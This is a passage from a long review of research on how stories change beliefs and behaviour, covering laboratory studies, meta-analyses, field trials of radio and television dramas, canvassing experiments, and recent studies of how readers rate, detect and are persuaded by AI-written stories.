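Readers seem to pick up some factual errors from novels, even though they know novelists aren't obliged to get their facts right. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed in 1991 that people absorb general claims from a story, even false ones such as "mental illness is contagious", more readily than details tied to its setting. For example, someone who watches a political drama may adopt its view of politics without coming to believe that its fictional president is in office.

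In 2006 Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave people stories that contained factual errors, such as a character saying that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers later repeated such errors in a quiz, even though the researchers had warned them that the stories might contain errors. Labelling a story as fiction also made little difference in Green and Brock's four experiments, where it was about as persuasive as when it was presented as fact. In a 2011 study, Green and Donahue told people who had just read a story that its author had made it up to deceive them. The readers thought less of the author, but their attitudes still shifted towards the views the story supported.

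But readers may pick up false facts whether or not they appear in a story. In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found that people gave more wrong answers after reading false facts in a list than after reading them in a story, and that absorption in the story made no difference. People seem to pick up a stray fact because they have seen it recently and it comes easily to mind. Absorption probably matters more for the lesson readers draw from the events, such as that shopping malls are dangerous.

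In a 2007 study by the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, participants read a story containing either true or false claims about the real world. The story changed their beliefs immediately, and the effect was larger two weeks later, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect. Participants also became less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had recovered two weeks later. The usual explanation for the sleeper effect is that people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim, so a reader may remember a claim about mental illness but forget that a character in a thriller made it.

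This seems to contradict the product experiment, in which a story's effect shrank by about a third in a day. The difference may be that readers of fiction have a reason to discount what they read, and they can forget that reason. Readers of Justin's review had no such reason, so forgetting could only weaken its effect. If this is right, a story's effect should grow over time mainly when people initially distrust its source.

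Fiction sometimes has no effect on beliefs. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested whether belief in conspiracies was affected by an episode of *The X-Files* in which a global elite uses alien technology to take over the United States. In the first study, 37 Belgians watched the episode before answering questions about conspiracies, and 41 answered the questions first. Those who had already watched it agreed slightly less with the conspiracy beliefs (4.35 compared with 4.83 on a 7-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, 166 people in Britain read a summary and watched only the last eight minutes, and the researchers again found no effect.

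The combined results were 20 times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it made people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. That ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed a persuasive episode would have. They designed the second study to detect an effect of about d = 0.4, so it could easily have missed one of 0.1. Still, the results count against the idea that an enjoyable conspiracy drama strongly affects its viewers.

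People who already tended to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, partly because they found it more plausible. Their beliefs made the story compelling, rather than the story shaping their beliefs. Nera and colleagues contrast this with *JFK*, Oliver Stone's film about the Kennedy assassination, which had changed viewers' beliefs in an earlier study. The film had no aliens, and Stone presented it as the product of serious research. In one study, an episode of *Law and Order* also increased support for the death penalty, but a film in favour of gay marriage did not change attitudes.

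### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

When results vary this much, a meta-analysis should be more reliable than any single experiment because it combines the results of many studies. But the main meta-analyses of stories addressed different questions. In 2014 van Laer and colleagues pooled 76 articles on whether absorbed readers agree more with a story, so their result has the same weakness as Green and Brock's first three experiments. In 2016 Braddock and Dillard pooled experiments that compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one. In 2015 Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics. Oschatz and Marker compared the effects of stories and other messages some time after people had read or watched them.

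*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed two older collections of experiments. One compared stories with other messages about health, and the other compared stories with statistics. The table converts correlations into approximate values of d.

| Meta-analysis | What the researchers compared the story with | Result |
|---|---|---|
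| van Laer and colleagues | The same story, read with less absorption | Absorbed readers agreed more with the story |
| Braddock and Dillard | No message, or an irrelevant one | Beliefs 0.35, attitudes 0.39, intentions 0.35, behaviour 0.47 |
| O'Keefe and Hoeken | A non-story message | Stories ahead by 0.13, all outcomes combined |
| O'Keefe and Hoeken | Statistics | Statistics ahead by 0.09, not statistically significant |
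| Zebregs and colleagues | Statistics | Statistics ahead on beliefs and attitudes, stories ahead on intentions |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-story message, measured later | Stories ahead on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but not significantly on beliefs |

Stories are clearly more persuasive than no message, although the figure for behaviour comes from only five studies. Their average advantage is roughly 0.35 over no message and 0.13 over another message on the same subject. These figures come from different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But they suggest that much of a story's effect comes from raising the subject and giving people a reason to change, which an argument can also do.

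The differences between outcomes are harder to interpret. A statistic about how common measles is bears directly on a parent's beliefs, while a story about someone deciding to vaccinate is closer to an intention. That would explain why Zebregs and colleagues found each form more effective on different outcomes. It would also fit with Oschatz and Marker, who did not find that stories had a lasting advantage on beliefs. Graeber and colleagues did find one after a day, but in a task designed to make statistics easy to confuse. The claim that stories produce longer-lasting beliefs than arguments do is plausible but not well established.

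### Why the average may not predict the next message

Stories have a small but statistically significant advantage on average. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that, for a clinic choosing between Ana's story and a leaflet, this doesn't show that the story is the better choice. The average describes how stories do across many comparisons, and the clinic is making only one.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range in which the average effect probably lies, while a 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar comparison would probably lie. The prediction interval is wider because effects vary from one pair of messages to the next. These figures compare stories with other messages, based on 34 comparisons with 9,330 people. The last column applies if the clinic measures intentions from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20.

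| | Correlation (r) | Approximate d | Points on the clinic's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the story | 0.067 | 0.13 | 3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.028 to 0.105 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 1 to 4 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.107 to 0.237 | −0.22 to 0.49 | −4 to 10 |

The clinic's story might beat the leaflet by 10 points or lose to it by 4. If the effects follow a bell curve, stories would do better in roughly four out of five new comparisons, which is useful to know if the two messages cost the same but is far from a guarantee.

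O'Keefe and Hoeken hoped to narrow the range of likely results by taking circumstances into account. They found six conditions in which stories had a significant average advantage, including when people read the message in print. But in all six, the prediction interval still included cases in which the other message would be more persuasive, by a margin larger than the story's average advantage. So researchers can't yet predict whether the clinic's story will persuade people better than the alternative.

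Stories aren't unusual in this respect. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that persuaders face, using 1,149 studies, and for 28 of them the prediction interval included effects in both directions. One exception was the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than those with less, by about d = 0.46 on average, and the whole prediction interval was above zero. Adding evidence therefore seems more effective and more dependable than switching to a story. Two messages can differ very little in effect even when both persuade well.

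### When stories beat arguments, and when they lose

Emotion seems to affect how well stories persuade. Freling and colleagues pooled experiments on anecdotes and statistics in 2020 and found that statistics were more persuasive overall, but anecdotes did better when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a serious threat to their own health. In the older collection of health experiments, stories had a stronger effect in audio or video. They worked for prevention and for detecting disease but not for giving up a habit, perhaps because a moving story about quitting smoking doesn't take away the viewer's craving.

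Lazić and Žeželj reviewed experiments on vaccination messages in 2021 and found that stories did better than statistics only about half the time, usually by a very small margin. Stories might have been expected to do better here, because vaccination involves both a frightening disease and much distrust. Messages that combined stories and statistics did slightly better than either alone, but few studies had tested the combination. The clinic may do best to print the outbreak figures underneath Ana's story. The figures could correct the impression that her case is typical, and the story could help parents remember the figures.

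A story that changes beliefs may not change behaviour. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, report an average correlation of only 0.17 between the two. The correlation is about 0.30 for beliefs about the consequences of an action, such as that a vaccine causes severe side effects, and about 0.12 for beliefs that something exists, such as a conspiracy. By that measure, the frightening story Ana heard from her neighbour was more likely to affect a child's health than an *X-Files* plot, even if both were equally believable.

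Laboratory comparisons may also underestimate the effect of stories, because the experimenter decides what each person reads, whereas people outside the laboratory can ignore a leaflet. In an experiment with weight-loss messages, Knobloch-Westerwick and Sarge found that people spent longer on messages about individual cases than on messages with general figures, and that the individual cases led to more change in behaviour. If ten times as many people follow a broadcast drama as read a leaflet, the drama could change more minds even if it persuades each person slightly less.

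## Field trials of dramas and personal stories

Charities and broadcasters have long written health or social messages into soap operas and films that people would watch anyway, a practice called entertainment-education. Researchers have tested some of these dramas, as well as stories told in person, on people in their everyday lives. Most of these field trials compare a story with an unrelated one, so they can show that the story changed people, but rarely that it changed them more than an argument would have.

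### A radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, a genocide killed about three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi minority, after a radio station had broadcast jokes and commentary against them for months. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two fictional communities whose tensions over land end in an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Other characters explain directly how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

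*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested the drama *Musekeweya* in 12 communities, with 40 adults in each. Paluck paired similar communities and randomly chose one from each pair to hear the drama, while the other heard a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and drinks and played four 20-minute episodes to each group.

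The drama did little to change listeners' beliefs about its lessons. Both groups agreed to the same extent that violence builds up gradually and that bystanders share responsibility for it. Listeners to *Musekeweya* were slightly less likely than the others to believe that traumatised people can recover, the opposite of what the writers intended. Paluck suggests that people resisted these messages because they had so much experience of their own. One participant recalled that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain", which seems to conflict with the lesson that violence builds up gradually.

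Answers about how people should behave changed more. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance after a year of the drama. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

Their behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and tapes of the drama, then discreetly noted how people decided to share them. In the control communities, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. The *Musekeweya* groups argued more, raising seven objections to the first proposal across the six pairs of communities, compared with one in the control groups. People thought this discussion was off the record, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers. But these numbers are small, and two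 or three more objections in the control groups would have made the difference much less impressive.

Paluck concluded that the drama had changed perceived social norms, meaning what people think others do or ought to do, rather than personal beliefs. This conclusion depends partly on how she classified the questions. She counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm, although it reads like a belief, and the question about marriage asked what people would tell their own children. A safer conclusion is that the drama changed what listeners considered acceptable to say and do, but not their understanding of violence and trauma. She did not test whether the changes lasted beyond the year.

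A later trial in Uganda, reported in 2020 by Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper, had a similar result. The researchers showed villagers short dramas about violence against women during film screenings. Months later, viewers were more willing to report such violence, but their views on whether it was ever justified had barely changed.

### A television series in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people's relationships, made to encourage HIV testing and safer sex. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested it with about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in 80 urban areas of south-west Nigeria. They randomly assigned each area to screenings of either *Shuga* or a drama series without health messages.

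Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV, and the drama had roughly doubled the share who got tested for it, from about 3% to 6%. Among women, chlamydia infections were less than half as common as in the control group. Few women in either group were infected, but a medical test has the advantage that participants can't change the result to please a researcher.

The researchers also tried to add social pressure by showing some viewers clips about what their peers thought and inviting others to bring friends. Neither made a detectable difference, so information may have mattered more than norms in this trial. That could be because young Nigerians still had facts to learn about HIV, whereas Rwandans already knew a great deal about violence.

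### Films about female genital cutting in Sudan

In parts of Sudan, many families have their daughters' genitals cut, partly because they believe it makes girls pure or easier to marry. Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, made four versions of a 90-minute film about an extended family. The control version contained only a plot about love and deception. The others added about 27 minutes in which relatives disagree about whether to cut their daughters. In one version they argue about values such as health and religion, in another about marriage prospects, and in the third about both. Nobody who supports cutting is a villain. At the end, the family nervously raises the subject with the grandfather, who approves of abandoning the practice.

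The researchers used an implicit association test to infer attitudes from how quickly people sorted words or pictures into pairs. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned individuals to a film and tested them straight afterwards. The sample was 189 people in five communities, according to Nature Asia. In the control group, 36% had more positive than negative associations with uncut girls, compared with 67% to 73% of those who saw the other films. Effect sizes ranged from d = 0.55 to 0.64.

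The second experiment involved 7,729 people in 122 communities. Vogt and colleagues assigned neighbouring communities to the same film so that people who had seen different versions would not discuss them with each other. About a week after the screening, only the film covering both values and marriage had a detectable effect, of about d = 0.10. It worked mainly on people who had been less negative about uncut girls before the screening.

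Much of the first effect had probably faded, but the two experiments also tested different people under different conditions. The film that still had an effect was the one whose characters used the widest range of arguments. This fits the laboratory finding that more evidence makes a message more persuasive, and it shows how some of a drama's influence can come from the arguments in it. Vogt and colleagues found that communities with less favourable scores on the test tended to have higher rates of cutting, but they did not measure whether any family that saw the films gave up the practice.

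### Canvassers who exchange stories with voters

Few field trials compare a persuasive conversation with and without stories. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) made this comparison with canvassers who visited voters in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections. The researchers recruited 7,870 people through an apparently unrelated survey and randomly assigned each to one of three conversations. The canvassers reached 2,374 of them.

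In the full version, the canvasser asked what the voter thought of unauthorised immigrants and told a story about an immigrant they knew. They then asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, and listened without criticising anything the voter said. They also corrected misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. A shorter version left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments. The control group had a one-minute chat about another subject.

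Kalla and Broockman ran two more trials on attitudes to transgender people. In one, canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. In the other, canvassers and voters exchanged stories by telephone. The table compares each version with a control conversation. Its figures average the follow-up surveys and combine measures of policy views and prejudice.

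| Subject | Version of the conversation | Effect (d) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02, not significant | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people | Video, personal stories and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people | Video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | Personal stories and arguments | 0.04 | 1 month |

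The effects were small but lasted unusually long. In the immigration trial, voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the control group. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost immediately, and the estimated effect on those who took part properly was larger (d = 0.12). In the trials on attitudes toward transgender people, the effect persisted after researchers showed participants an opposing advertisement partway through the follow-up surveys.

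The full conversations about immigrants averaged 11 minutes and the shorter ones 5, so the extra time might explain the difference in their effects. Kalla and Broockman reply that in the second trial, the longer conversations did no better than the shorter ones. The effect of the stories is harder to separate from that of sympathetic listening, since the canvassers always combined them. A voter may become less defensive because a stranger has taken her experiences seriously. A follow-up, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), distinguished three uses of stories and found the best support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group facing prejudice. This suggests that voters are influenced more by hearing a story than by telling one.

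### Soap operas and smaller families in Brazil

Between 1970 and 1991, the average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 5.8 to 2.9. During the same period, the Globo network spread from four areas to more than 3,000. Most of the women in its evening soap operas had no children. La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared fertility in areas that received the signal at different times. According to Walsh and colleagues, the three researchers estimated that Globo reduced fertility by about 7%, nearly two thirds of the effect of increased schooling over the period. Seven per cent of 5.8 is about 0.4 of a child, so other causes must account for most of the fall.

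There is some evidence that the soap operas themselves mattered, rather than television in general. La Ferrara and colleagues found no similar effect for a rival network that relied heavily on imported programmes. They also found that the 20 most popular baby names in an area included the name of a main character from that year's soap operas in about a third of the areas with Globo, compared with fewer than a tenth of the areas without it. But the names show that parents watched and liked the programmes, not that the plots persuaded them to have fewer children.

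Globo's signal did not reach areas at random. Comparing each area with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences, such as those between rich and poor regions, but it does not help if the signal tended to arrive at the same time as new jobs, roads or clinics. Globo also brought news and advertisements, which could have changed what people wanted for their families.

In 2015, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine used a natural experiment to estimate that the American reality series *16 and Pregnant* had reduced teenage births by about 4%. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner later showed that births were following different trends in areas where MTV was more popular before the series began, so the series might not have caused the difference.

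### The average effect of entertainment-education

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 controlled studies of health dramas and similar material. The average effect was 0.28, on much the same scale as d, after excluding one study with an extreme result. With that study included, the average falls to 0.15 and is no longer statistically significant (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.34).

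The effect on knowledge was the largest, at 0.48 after the researchers again excluded the extreme study. The effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were all between 0.16 and 0.18. Dramas about preventing illness had an average effect of 0.32, while those about giving up a habit had none. As in the laboratory, the average effect depended heavily on what the control group received, and was 0.60 when it received nothing and 0.19 when it received other material.

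These averages are a poor guide to how well a new drama will work. Doré and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. They also found signs of publication bias, and only four studies used objective measures. Their average includes laboratory studies, so it doesn't show how well dramas work in the field.

### What the laboratory leaves out

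Participants in laboratory studies usually read one story, once and alone. The Rwandan groups listened to about 48 episodes over a year and had time to become attached to the characters. They nicknamed pretty girls in their communities after the heroine and people accused of killing after the villain. Repetition probably helped, but Paluck gave every group the same number of episodes, so she couldn't measure how much.

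Listening together may matter because each person learns how the others react. In an experiment in Mexico published in 2019, Eric Arias found that a radio drama about violence against women changed attitudes and perceived norms when the whole community could hear it, but not when people listened privately. A chatbot that tells each user a different story would lack this source of influence, unless users passed the stories on.

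Discussion can also increase intolerance. In a later trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Paluck added a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss a radio drama about conflict. Listeners who heard both programs talked more, but were less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked than those who heard only the drama.

Field trials only partly solve the problem that audiences outside experiments can switch off. Researchers organised the listening sessions in Rwanda and the screenings in Nigeria and Sudan. Kalla and Broockman drew the 7,870 people in the immigration trial from a survey to which they had invited 217,600 voters, so fewer than 4% of those invited took part in the trial. Brazilian viewers chose what to watch, but the cause of the change in Brazil is much less certain.

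### Are the effects larger or smaller in the field?

Stories tend to change attitudes less in randomised field trials than in the laboratory. The lasting effects in Sudan and in the canvassing trials were around d = 0.1, compared with an average of 0.39 in laboratory studies that compared a story with no message. Part of the gap arises because laboratory participants usually answer within minutes, often about subjects they care little about, while the field trials tested long-held views after a week or more.

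Doré and colleagues describe an earlier review that reached the opposite conclusion, with larger effects in field studies. But most of the studies in that review were observational, and people who choose to watch a drama about HIV may already be more concerned about it.

Effects on behaviour are not clearly smaller in the field than in the laboratory. The rise in HIV testing from 3% to 6% in the Nigerian trial corresponds to about d = 0.4 by a standard conversion, close to the laboratory average of 0.47. Both figures are uncertain, because the laboratory average comes from five studies and the Nigerian figure from a single drama about an easy, specific action. Field trials have also found changes in what people consider acceptable to say or do, which few laboratory studies measure. The trials provide much less evidence that stories can overturn beliefs people have formed from their own experience.

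## Experiments with stories written by AI

People wrote all the dramas and personal stories in those field trials. Experiments with AI-written stories are newer, and more of them test whether readers like the stories than whether the stories change beliefs. Most of the studies below tested models that companies have since replaced, so each result applies primarily to the model named with it.

### How readers rate AI stories

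Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in September 2023, write stories on the same topics. Another 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, with no mention of AI. Readers of the students' stories were slightly more absorbed, scoring 4.90 on a 7-point scale against 4.65 for the AI stories (d = 0.21). But they didn't enjoy the students' stories more, or find them more original or thought-provoking.

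Words such as "I" and "me" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap. But the researchers didn't vary the pronouns separately, so something else about first-person stories could be responsible. For example, students who write "I" may be describing their own experiences. If the pronouns themselves are the cause, a user could remove most of the gap by asking the model for a first-person story.

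In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the AI stories as more absorbing and better. They liked the AI stories most when they wrongly believed that a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). With only three human stories, one weak one could account for much of the AI stories' advantage.

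*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a harder test, which compared AI with writers trained at leading American creative writing programmes. Writers and models each produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers chose between one human and one AI excerpt, shown without labels. The table shows the approximate share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won, calculated from the published odds ratios.

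| Readers | AI excerpt from | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Instructions and examples | 27% | 29% |
| 28 trained writers | Fine-tuned model | 58% | 74% |
| 516 other college-educated readers | Instructions and examples | 57% | 51% |
| 516 other college-educated readers | Fine-tuned model | 70% | 80% |

Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to the loss of habits, such as clichés, that had put off the trained readers. A 450-word excerpt doesn't test whether a model can sustain a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, which may not be what they do best.

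These studies disagree partly because they tested different models. GPT-3.5 lost slightly to students, while later models did better against stronger competition. The choice of readers also matters. Trained writers strongly preferred human writing to excerpts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while other readers narrowly preferred the same AI excerpts. So does the choice of human writers, since graduate students are easier to beat than prize-winning novelists. Appel and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

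Ease of reading may explain much of the rest. Weisberg suggests that AI stories are clearer and more direct, and that they usually state their themes where human writers leave readers to infer them. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories that found the same habit, along with tidy, single-track plots. Trained readers tend to regard this as bad writing, but someone reading a short story for a paid survey may welcome it. Stating the theme could also affect persuasion, because a reader who is told the moral is less likely to come away with a different one, though she may also notice that she is being taught a lesson.

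Ordinary readers don't always prefer stories by professional authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports an informal test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, who posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, he and three other established authors wrote four of them, and ChatGPT 5 wrote the rest. Readers preferred the AI stories and couldn't reliably identify them. The voters were volunteers, and the human authors, who normally write long novels, had to work at a length that suits a model well.

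By 2025, models were matching or beating many human writers at very short fiction, as judged by general readers. There is much less evidence about novels, or about whether readers would want to read a second story by the same model.

### What an AI label does

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, studied how labeling writing as AI-generated affects readers' ratings, in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In a typical experiment, everyone read the same story or poem by ChatGPT, but some were told that an AI had written it and others that a person had. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*. A drop of that size would take a story from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

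The researchers tried many ways of reducing this penalty, but none worked reliably. They changed the narrator from "she" to "I", replaced the human characters with animals or aliens, gave the AI a name and a picture, and described it as a tool that people use. Telling readers that a person had written the story with help from AI lowered ratings about as much as telling them that AI had written it alone. Even stories that had won a human writing competition lost appeal when the researchers attributed them to AI.

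Readers who saw the label thought the writing less authentic, which may be why they liked it less. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the research, found no meaningful effect of disclosure. The later experiments were larger and more varied, and people may also have liked ChatGPT less once the novelty wore off. Attitudes could change again as AI writing becomes more common.

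Labeling a text as written by a human or by AI can change which text readers prefer. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked GPT-4 to write its own versions of 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models judged whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage matched each style better.

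| What the judges saw | People chose the AI text | Language models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55% | 49% |
| Correct labels | 48% | 30% |
| Labels swapped | 62% | 64% |

The label saying where a story came from affected the models more than twice as much as it affected people. Developers often use one model to judge another's writing during training, and a model given this label may select for something other than the story's quality.

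Labeling a story as AI-written can lower its ratings without making people less willing to finish it. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, showed people part of it, and asked what they would give to read the rest. Abel reports that the 654 participants rated the story lower when it had an AI label, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money, or do as much work, to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

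However, self-published books with signs of AI writing sold less than others in a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 titles, which Holloway mentions in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*. But people who use AI to write books may also spend less on editing and advertising, so the sales figures don't show that readers disliked the prose.

Without a label, readers are poor at identifying AI stories. Sears and Weisberg gave another 905 people two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, while guessing would give 50%. The 40% result might mean that readers assumed the story they preferred was the human one. Experience with AI helped people tell the stories apart, but familiarity with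 fiction didn't. Similarly, in the study by Appel and colleagues, only heavy chatbot users showed some ability to tell the difference.

People do somewhat better with other kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice, and were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Detection software does much better, unless the model has been fine-tuned. One detector identified as AI-written 97% of the excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained with ordinary instructions, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Readers who would discount a story written by AI therefore depend on someone to label it honestly.

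### Whether AI stories change beliefs

These ratings don't show that readers came to believe anything new. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) measured beliefs as well as absorption. In three preregistered experiments, they compared stories that social scientists had used in research and campaigns with versions written by GPT-4. Readers' beliefs often moved as far towards the AI stories as towards the human ones.

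The AI and human versions differed more in how people read them. Chu and Liu report that readers raised fewer objections to the AI version in two experiments and about as many in the third. Readers were less absorbed in the AI version in one experiment and about equally absorbed in the other two. Chu and Liu think GPT-4's stories seemed true to life because they were coherent. If so, GPT-4 might be better suited to writing stories for health campaigns than to writing novels.

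The AI stories provoked fewer objections than human stories but weren't generally more persuasive, which doesn't fit well with the theory that stories persuade by reducing counterarguing. Slightly weaker absorption may have cancelled out the benefit, or the objections readers report may not much affect what they end up believing. Either way, human stories are a modest benchmark, since they were only about d = 0.13 more persuasive than other messages in the pooled laboratory experiments.

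Chu and Liu also varied the authorship label. Readers who thought AI had written a story were less absorbed, objected more and agreed with it less, whoever the real author was. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that people don't like to think a story is by AI, "whether it was or not". In Green and Donahue's study, by contrast, learning afterwards that an author had lied didn't undo the story's effect. Labelling a story beforehand may therefore reduce its influence more than correcting it afterwards.

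An AI story can also change how people regard each other without changing their views. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with an American school district during a bitter local dispute over redrawing its school zones. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to combine 2,480 comments from residents into 124 first-person stories, which people then checked. In a controlled experiment, stories built mainly from experiences produced more respect and trust than stories built mainly from opinions. The stories didn't change participants' positions on diversity in education.

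### Writing a story about one's own future

All these stories were about someone else. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and works in four steps before and during the writing.

Suppose Ana fills in the system's form and mentions her two children and her drive to work. The system first writes an opening, which might place her at a petrol station where the card reader has stopped working because someone has attacked the satellites it depends on. It then predicts what else would go wrong in her day and arranges these events into a plot that she doesn't see. Finally, Ana continues the story herself. Whenever she pauses mid-sentence, the system suggests the next few words, and she can accept them or keep typing.

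In early tests, people objected when they typed "I was" and the system supplied a feeling they didn't have, so the researchers told it to continue the events and leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. In the finished stories, the AI text was full of places and objects, while participants added words such as "feel", "worried" and "panic". Participants accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six.

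Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 1,007 Americans, the treatment group used the system for about six minutes to write a story about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert-written story on the same subject, about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy in the first experiment and daily life after a satellite attack in the second. The other used the system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

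Afterwards, everyone answered questions about policy and about psychological closeness, meaning how concrete and relevant to their own lives the issue felt. The table gives the personal story's advantage over each control group in standard deviations, the same scale as d.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
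| Felt closeness | Unrelated co-writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated co-writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

The system made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes substantially only on satellites. The difference between closeness and attitudes is even clearer in the control groups, which can be compared by subtraction because all three groups belong to one experiment. The expert story raised closeness over unrelated writing by 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44 for science funding and 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52 for satellites. The corresponding differences in attitudes were 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06 and 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13. So a story can make an issue feel about half a standard deviation closer while hardly affecting what people think the government should do. The expert stories were therefore a weak comparison,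 and a system could beat them without being very persuasive.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views about science funding than about satellite security. News media had covered science funding about 30 times as much in the previous two years, and people's political ideology better predicted their answers about it. Participants who said they knew little about science funding did change their attitudes, by 0.32 compared with the expert story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, while the others barely changed theirs. Confident answers were also harder to change in the choice blindness experiments.

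The questions may account for some of the difference. The first experiment measured attitudes with only two questions, and one asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about a future doctor's appointment gives participants little reason to change their answer to that question. The second experiment used seven questions about importance, spending and voting.

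Closeness predicted the change in attitudes better than transportation (absorption in the story) did. The researchers pooled both experiments and divided the system's effect on attitudes, relative to the expert stories, among possible routes. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 standard deviations, and closeness that led to absorption accounted for another 0.05. Absorption that didn't come from closeness contributed nothing. If this is right, a story persuades more by seeming to be about the reader's own life than by absorbing the reader.

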